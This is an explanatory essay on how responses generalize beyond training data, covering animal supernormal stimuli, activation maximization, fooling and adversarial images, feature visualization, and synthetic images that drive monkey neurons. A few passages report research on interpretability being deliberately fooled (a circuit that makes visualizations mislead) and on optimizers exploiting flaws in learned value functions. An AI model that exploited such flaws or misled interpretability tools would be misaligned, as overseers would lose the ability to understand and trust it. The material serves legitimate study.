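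In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) found two patterns throughout the research on how animals respond to new stimuli. Along some dimensions, such as wavelength, a change redistributes a constant amount of stimulation among the cells of a sense organ. Responses then peak close to a familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to that stimulus. Along dimensions of intensity, the amount of stimulation changes, and the response often keeps rising, so some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one.

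The review found these patterns in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people, and in both learned and inherited responses. It also found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. Experiments on trained pigeons may therefore help explain how gulls respond to eggs.

In their earlier paper, Ghirlanda and Enquist traced the difference to the sense organs. Each color receptor in the eye responds most to one wavelength and less to others. As a light moves from 550 toward 500 nm, some receptors respond less and others more, until the pattern of responses has little in common with the one at 550 nm. A louder noise mostly excites the same cells more strongly, so the pattern stays the same. Trained networks behaved similarly. Their outputs tended to keep changing when an input was scaled up without changing its pattern, and to drift toward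 a constant when the pattern became unfamiliar.

Their model represents a stimulus s as a list of receptor activations, each between 0 and 1. The overlap between two stimuli is the sum of the products of their activations, receptor by receptor:

s · t = s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + sₙtₙ

If s⁺ is the rewarded stimulus and s⁻ the unrewarded one, the model ranks any new stimulus s by

d(s) = s · s⁺ − s · s⁻ = s · (s⁺ − s⁻)

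A higher d means a stronger response, although the model does not specify how much stronger. The right-hand side is the same kind of weighted sum as a direction in a network's activation space. d always increases along the straight line from s⁻ through s⁺.

For example, suppose that four receptors respond to a noise, each with activation 0.3 at the unrewarded volume and 0.6 at the rewarded volume, while all other receptors stay constant. If each of the four has activation z for a new noise, then d = 4 × 0.3 × z = 1.2z, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, d is 0.36 for the unrewarded noise, 0.72 for the rewarded noise and 1.2 for a noise loud enough to bring the receptors to their maximum. If the quieter noise is the rewarded one, the sign reverses and d = −1.2z. The value is then highest at z = 0, which is silence, even though the animal learned that a quiet noise brings a reward.

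The same formula can produce a peak when the wavelength varies, because wavelengths follow a curved path in the space of receptor activations. Far from the training examples, this path reaches stimuli that overlap with neither s⁺ nor s⁻. If the receptors are evenly spaced and have bell-shaped sensitivities, each overlap is a bell curve, and d becomes Spence's difference with two curves of equal height. The same learning process can therefore produce a scale that is open-ended in one direction and peaked along another path.

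Spence's curves cannot explain the rats' behavior, because any combination of a few bell curves falls to zero far from their centers. *Intensity generalisation* (2002) finds the same problem with the general idea that animals respond to new stimuli according to their similarity to old ones. The rewarded stimulus is most similar to itself, so similarity to it cannot explain why a more intense version draws a stronger response.

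Changing intensity is the most familiar way to move a stimulus along a straight line in receptor space, but it isn't the only one. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed an experiment with two white lamps whose total light stays constant. Suppose an animal earns a reward when the lamps are at 40 and 60 units, and nothing when they are at 60 and 40. The model predicts a stronger response to 20 and 80, and a still stronger one to 0 and 100, which amounts to a preference for extreme contrast between the lamps.

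Some evidence from wild birds fits this. In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus found that ringed plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white to their own, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. If the sand or gravel around the nest acts as the unrewarded stimulus, the dummy exaggerates the contrast that distinguishes an egg from it. Ghirlanda and Enquist call this conclusion provisional, because the plovers did not see eggs with other degrees of contrast. They suggest the same explanation for the colored eggs that gulls prefer to their own, which would answer the earlier question of what could have shifted the gulls' preference away from brown.

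Size probably works like loudness, because a larger object covers more of the retina and stimulates more receptors. This would explain why eggs still seemed to be getting more attractive at twice the natural length. Endler and Basolo (1998) list size, volume, frequency and brightness as traits for which animals can have open-ended preferences, and argue that such preferences keep sexual selection changing.

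Receptors have a maximum response, so no real response to intensity can rise forever, and experiments sometimes find a dip or a peak where the model predicts a steady rise. The model also explains responses to tilted lines poorly. Animals trained on a line at one angle respond less as the angle changes, much as they do with wavelength. But lines at different angles overlap only in the same small area near their centers, so overlap on the retina cannot explain the gradual decline. The brain must compare a more abstract property, such as the angle itself. To predict whether responses keep rising along a scale, we would need to know how the system represents its inputs internally, and describing them in physical units may not be enough.

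### Zebra finches and their parents' beaks

A pigeon is interested in green light only while it expects grain. Young zebra finches learn from their parents what a mate should look like, and this preference lasts longer. A male comes to prefer females whose beaks match his mother's and to avoid those whose beaks match his father's, so the father's beak serves as the unrewarded stimulus.

ten Cate and Verzijden (2006), in *Sexual imprinting can induce sexual preferences for exaggerated parental traits*, tested whether this learning also produces peak shift. They painted the beaks of white zebra finch parents with nail polish while the parents raised their sons. In one group the mother's beak was orange and the father's red, and in the other group the colors were reversed. When the sons reached sexual maturity, the researchers presented them with eight females whose beaks they had also painted.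 Some had the colors of the parents, while others had a more extreme orange or red than either parent. The measure of preference was how many courtship songs a male sang to each female.

Males sang most to females with an exaggerated version of their mother's beak color, less to females with the mother's actual color, and little to females whose beaks matched or exaggerated the father's. Reversing the parents' colors reversed the preference, so an inborn liking for red or for orange cannot explain the result. Unlike the red rod shown to gull chicks, the exaggerated females also kept most of the features the males were looking for, because a female with an unusually orange beak is otherwise a normal female zebra finch.

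The experiment does not show where the preference would end, because a test with eight females could include only a few steps past the mother's color. Changing a beak from orange to red probably changes the pattern of stimulation more than it increases the amount, so by analogy with the pigeons we expect a peak beyond the most extreme beak tested.

Even a peaked preference could shift a long way over many generations. If sons prefer females whose beak color is slightly more extreme than their mothers', those females may leave more offspring. The next generation of sons would then learn from more extreme mothers, and their preference would peak at a still more extreme color. The range each male learns from would therefore move over the generations, even though his own preference stays close to it. This would require beak color to be heritable and the preference to affect how many offspring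 a female has, and the experiment tested neither.

In zebra finches, females do most of the choosing. The Max Planck Society's *Fathers are no role models* (2010) describes a study of more than 350 birds in which neither genes nor early rearing determined the type of male that females preferred. The painted-beak results may therefore be better evidence of how learning can shape a preference than of how mate choice usually works in this species.

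### Small networks and the signals that evolved to please them

Males with elaborate tails or plumage raise the same question on a longer timescale. In 1993 two zoologists in Sweden, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak, used artificial neural networks to test whether a preference for such ornaments could arise just from learning to recognize a male.

*Turning on the sexually fastidious female* (Down To Earth, 1993) describes a network that Enquist and Arak trained to represent a female bird's response to males. Its input represented a male with a tail of a certain length, and the strength of its output represented the female's response. They used a procedure that mimicked natural selection to train the network to respond strongly to males with long tails and weakly to males with short ones. Training left the network biased toward certain forms of the signal. When the males' tails could evolve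 in response, they grew longer, even when longer tails made the males less likely to survive.

Like the pigeons' preference for 540 nm, the network's preference was a byproduct of learning to tell two stimuli apart, in this case two kinds of tail. But a longer tail covers more of the network's input, so tail length should behave more like loudness than like wavelength. This makes the lack of a nearby peak less surprising.

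Enquist and Arak's second model, published in 1994, tested whether recognition also favors symmetrical patterns. Bullock and Cliff describe it in detail in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*. The network had a retina of 7 × 7 cells, each with a red, a green and a blue receptor, which gave it 147 inputs. These fed 15 hidden units, which fed a single unit that classified the pattern as the signal or not. The signal was a square of 5 × 5 colored pixels. The network had to distinguish it from three other patterns (one white, one black and one random), with every pattern appearing in nine positions and four orientations.

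A program alternated between changing the network and changing the signal. It made a slightly altered copy of the network and kept the copy if it recognized the signal better. After 100 attempts, it did the same with the signal, keeping any change that made the current network recognize it more reliably. This signal search is a simple form of the activation maximization that researchers later applied to large image classifiers. Here, however, the network also kept changing, so the signal it recognized best could change too.

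The score did little to favor extreme signals. The network accepted a pattern if its output, after a small random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.02, was above 0.5. An output of 0.56 therefore led to acceptance more than 99% of the time, and a stronger response would hardly improve the score. The signals still evolved purer, brighter colors than random patterns, along with marked symmetry.

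Dawkins and Guilford objected in 1995 that such models were too simple to show anything general about perception. They argued that real animals' recognition systems differ in important ways from these networks, especially those with few units that deal with a single dimension, and that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals might not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses. They also suspected that the preference for symmetry came from how Enquist and Arak had set up the model. They did not object to neural networks in general, since more sophisticated ones do capture known properties of vision.

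Bullock and Cliff's own experiments support the suspicion about symmetry. They repeated the 1994 study 20 times and again obtained symmetrical signals. Then they showed the patterns in 16 orientations instead of four, which is closer to how an animal sees objects. The signals became more uniform, tending toward blocks of a single bold color, which are symmetrical only because they look the same from every angle. Even when the researchers started with perfectly symmetrical patterns, the complex symmetry disappeared. The original training had favored patterns that looked the same after a quarter turn because it used only four orientations, at right angles to each other.

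The bright colors may also be partly an artifact. In *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, a longer version of the work, Bullock and Cliff (1996) note that the program kept color values between 0 and 1 by cutting back any change that would pass a limit. Changes near a limit were therefore smaller on average, which could make extreme colors more likely to persist. But the networks also had color preferences of their own. Some signals evolved from one bold color to another, such as from solid green to solid blue, depending on the network's initial weights. Two networks trained on the same task could thus lead to different extremes, much as the arbitrary weight w did in the earlier example of three functions.

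Simple networks have held up better on exaggeration. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that they reproduce detailed patterns in how animals respond to new stimuli if the input layer imitates real receptors. *Intensity generalisation* likewise found that several simple models can account for responses to both intensity and other dimensions, provided they represent stimuli realistically. On this evidence, how the stimulus enters the network matters most, and the number of units matters less. This answers part of Dawkins and Guilford's objection, but it does not show that the 1993 network had a realistic enough input, or that a simple network can handle cases such as tilted lines.

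Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) then examined whether these biases could produce costly signals when receivers learn their responses instead of inheriting them. Exaggerated signals might instead evolve because receivers learn them faster. Kamo and colleagues argue that faster learning cannot drive the evolution of costly signals unless the senders are related or the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly. This is probably because a sender that produces a costly, easily learned signal teaches receivers to respond to every sender that uses it, so others share the benefit.

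A bias in recognition does not have this problem, because a sender with a more attractive signal gets a stronger response immediately. Kamo and colleagues simulated senders evolving alongside network receivers, and their results supported the idea that such biases can make signals exaggerated and a burden to the sender. As with cuckoo chicks and their hosts, selection among the senders found the more attractive signals, and the burden of a signal could stop further exaggeration even where the receivers' preference had no peak.

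## Images that maximize a unit in an image classifier

Enquist and Arak's program improved its signals by trial and error. Researchers can search much faster in a modern image classifier, because the calculus used to train the network also gives the effect of each pixel on any unit. A classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories. Most of the classifiers in these experiments learned from ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, or from MNIST, which has 60,000 small images of handwritten digits.

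Activation maximization works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, this gives the change in activation that a slight increase in brightness would cause.
4. Change every pixel a little, in proportion to its gradient, so that the activation rises.
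5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Training uses the same kind of gradient to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the aim is to find

x* = arg max a(x)

which means the image for which a(x) is highest. Each step replaces x with

x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the method in this form. Most researchers also subtract a penalty:

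x* = arg max [a(x) − λ · R(x)]

The penalty R(x) is large for images the researcher considers implausible, and λ sets its weight. The search also needs a limit on the pixel values, because otherwise a unit's activation in a ReLU network may have no maximum.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, using digits and small patches of natural photographs. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the training images (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). They ran the search for each unit from nine random starting images. To their surprise, most led to roughly the same pattern. The patterns tended to look like parts of images.

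In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to the outputs of an ImageNet classifier, using the sum of squared pixel values as the penalty. They maximized a category's raw score instead of its probability. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so a search can raise the probability of "goldfish" by making every other category less likely, without adding anything that looks like a goldfish.

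### Confident labels for unrecognizable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, maximized the probability that the classifier assigned to each category. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the best image so far for each category. One version changed each pixel independently. The other evolved a small network that computes a pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. People had already used this second method to breed pictures of recognizable objects, so the researchers hoped it would do the same here.

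For digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, changing pixels independently gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% in 45 of the 1,000 categories. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to the confidence for natural photographs. Confidence was lowest for dogs and cats, possibly because ImageNet contains many similar breeds, so an image has to score high for one breed and low for the others.

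Many of the patterned images had a distinctive feature of the category. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background. Patterns often repeated many times, and removing some copies usually lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. The red rod that gull chicks peck at similarly exaggerates a few effective features and leaves out the head. People who knew the intended category could often see why the classifier had chosen it, but they would not have named it themselves.

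Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which produced mostly unrecognizable images that the classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence. When they added Simonyan's penalty, the images became more recognizable and the classifier's confidence fell slightly.

Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only to divide images into categories. The region of image space it assigns to a category can be far larger than the region real examples occupy, and a point deep inside the assigned region can get high confidence while being far from every example. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself is could discount such points. No such model worked well on ImageNet at the time, so they could not test this.

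"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also reports a test of whether counterexamples help. The experiment added fooling images to the training data as an extra category, trained a new network and searched for images that fooled it. On digits, 15 rounds made no difference, and the search still reached 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of that drop came from the network learning to recognize the image generator's style. It put 45 of 70 patterned pictures that people had bred in the "fooling" category, although it had never seen pictures like them and people could recognize the objects in them. Counterexamples can thus lower a response outside the training range, but mainly in the directions they cover.

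### Why an unconstrained search ends in noise

Without a penalty, gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier usually produces an image full of fine, rapidly varying patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare these images to optical illusions for a network. They found that some of what the unit really detects tends to appear if the search runs long enough, but the fine patterns dominate.

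A simple calculation shows how this can happen to a unit that works well on photographs. Suppose that the unit computes a weighted sum. It has a weight of 1 on a real feature, such as the presence of an ear, whose standard deviation across natural images is 1. It also has a weight of 0.02 on each of 10,000 irrelevant directions, such as faint pixel patterns, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. On natural images, the variance of the sum is

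1² · 1² + 10,000 · 0.02² · 0.1² = 1 + 0.04 = 1.04

The real feature therefore accounts for 96% of the variance, and anyone who tests the unit on photographs will conclude that it detects ears.

Now suppose that an optimizer can change the image in any direction, and that only the total distance is limited. The best way to raise the sum is to move along each direction in proportion to its weight. Each direction then contributes to the gain in proportion to its squared weight, and the ratio of the real feature to all the irrelevant directions is

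1² : 10,000 · 0.02² = 1 : 4

so 80% of the gain comes from the irrelevant directions. They also account for 80% of the squared distance, so most of the change to the image is noise.

If the total distance is 10, the real feature rises by 4.5 and each irrelevant direction shifts by 0.09, which is less than its normal standard deviation, so no single shift looks unusual. In a natural image, the irrelevant contributions mostly cancel out, and their total has a standard deviation of 0.2. After optimization, they all have the same sign and add up to 17.9, about 90 times that standard deviation.

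The irrelevant directions' share of the gain depends heavily on how many there are. With 100 instead of 10,000, it would be only 4%. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for these classifiers, has about 150,000 values that a search can change.

The same arithmetic explains adversarial examples, which are ordinary images that a classifier mislabels after a change too small for people to notice. In one case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, such a change caused a classifier to label an image of a lion as a "library". In the example above, moving a total distance of 1 along the irrelevant directions shifts each of them by 0.01, a tenth of its normal variation. The sum still rises by 2, as much as if the real feature had increased by two standard deviations.

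A trained network may have so many small, unhelpful weights because they barely increase its error on ordinary data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to separate points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. The essay reports that the network made no errors on 10 million test points, yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so adversarial examples existed even among points on the spheres themselves.

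Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that the faint patterns are relevant. They altered images of one category so that a classifier would assign them to another, and labeled them with the new category. A training image labeled "bicycle" might look like a bird to a person. A network trained only on these images still did well on normal photographs, so the faint patterns must carry real information about the category, even though people do not use them.

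Both explanations probably hold to some extent. When Nguyen and colleagues gave fooling images to a second ImageNet network that differed only in its random starting weights, it put 64% of them in the same category as the first network did. Both networks were more than 99% confident in the same category for only 6% of the images. The search therefore exploits some properties shared by networks trained on the same data and some specific to one network. Architecture matters too. Olah and colleagues suspect that the steps that shrink an image as it passes through a network contribute, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

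A network's training task may matter as much as the number of pixels. Erhan and colleagues got orderly patterns from networks trained on digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the same size as the digits in Nguyen and colleagues' fooling experiments. But Erhan's networks had learned to model or reconstruct images, in some cases by removing added noise, while Nguyen's had learned only to tell digits apart. The comparison is loose, because Erhan and colleagues maximized internal units and Nguyen and colleagues maximized the final output.

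### What penalties, priors and generators do

In the example with 10,000 directions, Simonyan's penalty on squared pixel values would not reduce the noise. For a weighted sum, the best image under this penalty still moves along each direction in proportion to its weight. A larger λ makes the whole image fainter but leaves the irrelevant share at 80%. In real classifiers, which are not weighted sums, the penalty helps somewhat.

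A penalty that measures each direction in units of its natural standard deviation works much better. The penalty is then the same for a shift of 0.1 along an irrelevant direction as for a shift of 1 in the real feature. Each direction contributes to the gain in proportion to its squared weight times its natural variance, which is also its contribution to the unit's variance on natural images.

| | Real feature | Irrelevant directions together |
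|---|---|---|
| Share of variance on natural images | 96% | 4% |
| Share of gain if total distance is limited | 20% | 80% |
| Share of gain if distance is in natural standard deviations | 96% | 4% |

Practical methods approximate this in ways that Olah and colleagues group into three families. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new penalties because earlier methods had produced less recognizable images.

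The first method penalizes differences between neighboring pixels or blurs the image at every step. Natural photographs have relatively little fine detail, so the penalty mostly limits variation in directions in which photographs rarely vary, though it also suppresses real edges.

The second method randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step. A fine pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the unit strongly when it moves slightly, but an ear is still recognizable. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. They also took the steps in a coordinate system where natural images vary about equally in every direction, which further reduced the noise.

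The third uses a prior, a model of which images are likely, that a network has learned from real data. One version uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The search changes those numbers instead of the pixels, so it can reach only images that the generator can make. Another version adds the log probability of the image to the objective. By Bayes' rule,

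log p(category | x) + log p(x) = log p(x | category) + log p(category)

The last term does not depend on the image, so this search finds the image that is most probable given the category. The result is a typical member of the category rather than an extreme one.

This makes images across the whole field ambiguous. If a generator produces a realistic dog, the unit may detect dogs, or a dog may only be the closest realistic image the generator could make to what the unit detects. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that with learned priors it may be unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior. The penalty in the table has the same problem. If a unit responded to faint patterns that carry information about the category, as Ilyas and colleagues found, the penalty would remove them and leave a clean picture of an ear.

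Even without a strong prior, one optimized image can mislead. Olah and colleagues found a unit whose image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. They optimized several more images together, with a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all of them showed fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responded to fur, including one of a spoon with a furlike texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so its response has several different peaks.

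Newer work applies these methods to new kinds of features, but the problem remains. *Probing the Probes* (2025) searched for images whose activations point in the direction of a concept. Its measure of alignment divides by the activation's length and so has a fixed maximum, but a simple search still often produced fine patterns like those in adversarial examples. The paper remedied this with the random transformations from 2017. *SALVE* (2025) visualized features that a second network had extracted from a classifier's activations. It combined random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighboring pixels.

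*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still lists fooling inputs as a problem and warns that penalties designed by hand may introduce outside bias. It describes recent methods that search over text prompts for a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and proposes its own method, which is meant to show a unit without loss. A generator trained on many photographs has its own bias, so it remains unclear whether an image reflects the unit or the generator's prior unless researchers can measure how much the prior contributes.

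### Classifiers that resist small changes

Developers can also change the network instead of the search. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image to make the network's error as large as possible, within a small distance ε, and the network learns from the altered image. Ordinary training minimizes the average error L on the training images. Adversarial training finds the weights θ that minimize

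average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all changes δ no longer than ε ]

where y is the correct category. In the example with 10,000 directions, an opponent who moves the image by ε can lower the sum by up to 2.24ε. Without the small weights, the most it could lower the sum is ε. Adversarial training therefore gives the network a reason to remove them that ordinary training barely provides.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without adversarial training. They started from photographs or noise and maximized single units in the layer just before the output, using no penalty or prior. For ordinary networks, the resulting images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. For adversarially trained networks, the images contained recognizable features, such as stripes. Each unit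 produced the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

This removes one form of the ambiguity, since nothing in the search favors natural images. But as the paper's title implies, the prior now comes from the training. The developers chose a kind of change that people ignore and trained the network to ignore it too. The clean images show what these networks detect, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary classifier detects.

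Images that maximize the score of a whole category also look better when the network is adversarially trained. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximized the category scores of one such network and obtained fairly realistic pictures. That network was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, compared with about 57% for the older network that Nguyen and colleagues had fooled. If faint patterns carry real information, a network that ignores them should lose some accuracy.

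These pictures did better than those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one standard measure of quality and worse on another. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, they scored 259 to BigGAN's 233. On a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often work on other classifiers as well. An image optimized for one learned score can therefore do well on another without being as good as either score indicates.

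The search began from a blurry random image with the typical colors and layout of the category and stayed within a fixed distance of it, so the pictures do not show where a much longer search would end. Adversarially trained networks can also guide other generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a diffusion model produced better images when guided by one of these networks than when guided by an ordinary classifier.

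Gaziv and colleagues tested whether image changes that fool an adversarially trained classifier also affect people. They altered photographs by a distance of up to 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Changes that moved the classifier to another category also changed what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect. For these images, the classifier's response and human perception agreed well outside the range of ordinary photographs. The result also suggests that human vision is sensitive to small changes in certain directions, although finding those directions required a well-trained network.

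### How much an extreme image reveals about ordinary ones

Researchers usually maximize a unit to learn what it does on natural images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well this works. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activate part of a classifier, and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. The example images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah's method.

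In the first experiment, ten people with experience of such networks were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and people scored only slightly higher on units chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones.

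The test images were photographs, which may seem to give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how a unit responds to natural images. The test was also easy, because each pair contained one of the most and one of the least activating photographs. The synthetic images thus show something about how a unit ordinarily behaves, but less than examples from inside the training range do.

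In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to what the unit responds to in natural images. They added a small circuit to a classifier so that one unit responded to feathers in natural images but to donuts during visualization. The circuit switched between the two responses using a detector that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. When they did this to every output unit, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Like the three functions, the original and altered classifiers behave similarly inside the training range and differently outside it, but here the difference was deliberate.

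The next test used an unaltered classifier. If the network processes an optimized "cat" image as it does a photograph of a cat, the two should activate similar units before the output. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activity produced by an optimized image was no more similar to that produced by photographs of its own category than the activity from photographs of unrelated categories was. The similarity rose only in the last third. The same output can therefore come from quite different activity inside the network.

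Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing the images with the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee a useful prediction for any other image, even if we know that the function is a neural network. Training examples do not determine the extremes either. The proof is a worst-case result. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, so in the classifiers people train, the extreme images and the responses to ordinary images are usually related.

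### From categories to values

Geirhos and colleagues report that optimized images usually activate a unit far more than any natural image does. A unit's response therefore keeps rising well outside the training range, although a category's probability levels off at 100%. The researchers wrote the program that does all the searching for these images.

A classifier's training doesn't define what it would mean for an image to be more of a goldfish than any real goldfish. An enormous "goldfish" activation therefore has no correct interpretation, and noise that maximizes the goldfish unit is an error. Rewards, however, come in degrees, and a reward larger than any in training can still be real, so an input at the extreme of a value scale could be exactly what the scale was meant to favor.

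But the arithmetic of the 10,000 directions does not depend on what a unit represents. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* applies this to AI systems that choose actions. A function that rates actions correctly on almost every natural input may still be unsafe to use in a very large search, because the search can find unnatural inputs on which the function is wrong. Researchers have already run similar searches on scores closer to value, for example by optimizing images for a language model's stated preferences.

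The essay recounts a 2018 disagreement between two AI safety researchers about whether better training can solve this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep flaws that a powerful intelligence could find. Paul Christiano thought that with enough capacity and data, adversarial training would probably work. The essay tentatively favors Christiano's view, mainly because of Gaziv's results.

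One commenter on the essay doubts that adversarial training would work for values as it does for images. The method relies on knowing the correct label after a small change, since a slightly altered picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird. A system searching through possible futures would not be limited to small changes, and no simple rule gives the value of a future very different from anything in the training data. Developers could ask people to judge such cases, but this would be slow and expensive, and human judgment may have its own adversarial examples.

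## Synthetic images that drive neurons in monkey visual cortex

To find an image that maximizes a unit's activation in a classifier, an algorithm uses the network's weights to calculate the effect of each pixel. Neuroscientists don't have the weights of a brain, so they have used two other methods. One is to fit a model that predicts how fast a neuron will fire, then search for the image with the highest predicted rate. A group at MIT published a study using this method in 2019. The other is to show images to a live animal and let an algorithm alter the ones that make the neuron fire most, as a group led from Harvard did in a study published the same year. Both groups worked with macaque monkeys, and both produced images that often made neurons fire faster than any natural image in the comparison.

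The neurons are in a chain of brain areas that process what an animal sees. Primary visual cortex, or V1, comes first and responds to simple features such as edges at a particular angle. V4 is in the middle, and inferotemporal cortex, or IT, is near the end. Many IT cells respond to faces, bodies or places. These cells represent what is in view, not its value. Their training range is less well defined than a classifier's because it includes everything the monkey has ever seen.

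### Images designed with a model of V4

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT started with a network that had learned to classify more than a million images. They showed images to the network and to monkeys, and used the responses to match neurons in V4 with units in the network. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that they did this for 5 to 40 neurons at a time. The matched network could then predict a neuron's response to any image, so the researchers could search for changes to an image that raised the predicted response. Finally, they showed the new images to the monkeys and measured the neurons' actual responses.

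Synthetic images made neurons in monkey visual cortex fire 39% faster than the highest rate that regular images had produced, according to the Simons Foundation's *Recurrent Connections Improve Neural Network Models of Vision* (2019). The synthetic images contained patches of repeating texture and did not look like natural objects. In a harder test, the researchers tried to activate one neuron while keeping its neighbors quiet, and for most neurons they did so with little increase in the neighbors' activity.

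Ren and Bashivan (2024) later reused the recordings in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* and count 232 neurons across all sessions in three monkeys, although the test of maximum firing may have covered fewer. Each "natural" image was a computer rendering of an object at a random position, size and angle, placed over an unrelated photograph. The 39% margin is relative to these images and might have been smaller against a wider sample of what monkeys see.

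The model predicted neural responses much less accurately for the synthetic images it was used to design than for natural ones (54% versus nearly 90%, according to MIT News). Ren and Bashivan found the same gap across many networks. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was above 0.6 for 85% of neurons on natural images but for only 38% on synthetic ones, where it was below 0.4 for another 40%. Fitting the model to synthetic images instead improved its predictions for those but left it almost unable to predict responses to natural ones.

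We should expect some of this gap, because a search tends to find a model's overestimates. The researchers measured the 39% in the neurons themselves, so it doesn't depend on the model being right. Models built on adversarially trained networks often did better on the synthetic images, which fits the earlier finding that such networks and human observers respond to similar changes in a photograph. But the most robust networks were not consistently the best predictors.

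### Images bred by feedback from live neurons

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that drive a neuron without using a model of the neuron. Their generator, trained on more than a million photographs, turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a color picture. Each experiment began with 40 random gray textures. A monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second. The researchers counted the spikes at one recording site in IT, where the electrode picked up a single neuron or a small group. An algorithm kept the ten lists that had produced the most spikes and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating lists from the same generation. This continued for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

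The response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, across six monkeys. The strongest response to a synthetic image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. In the other 21, the difference was not significant.

In a test with 2,550 natural pictures, one site responded most strongly to a photograph of a person who looked after the monkeys, wearing a protective mask and gown. The margin was small, about 4 spikes per second, and the synthetic images might have come first if the researchers had left out photographs like this one. Ponce and colleagues also tried their method on an artificial classifier, where they could compare the evolved images with more than 1.4 million photographs. For most units, the evolved image produced higher activation than any photograph. For a unit that detects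 honeycomb, the activation was about 1.4 times that of the best photograph. A monkey can look at only a few thousand pictures, so the claim that a synthetic image drives a neuron more strongly than any natural image is less secure than the same claim about a classifier unit.

The evolved images kept some features of the objects that the cells normally respond to but, like the gull chicks' rod, left out much of the object. One neuron responded most to photographs of monkeys' heads and torsos. In experiments on different days, the images evolved for it all showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown region with several dark spots. A site that responded most to photographs of places produced straight-edged shapes, and another site consistently produced a black dot on tan, which may represent a single eye. Other images matched nothing that the researchers could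 name.

Ponce and colleagues also tested whether a site's evolved image helps predict its responses to ordinary photographs. They used a layer of a classifier to rank photographs by their similarity to the evolved image. The most similar photographs drew stronger responses than those in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking, and the evolved images drew the strongest of all. Responses thus seem to increase with similarity to the evolved image, from natural photographs up to the evolved image itself.

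### Face cells that respond most to caricatures

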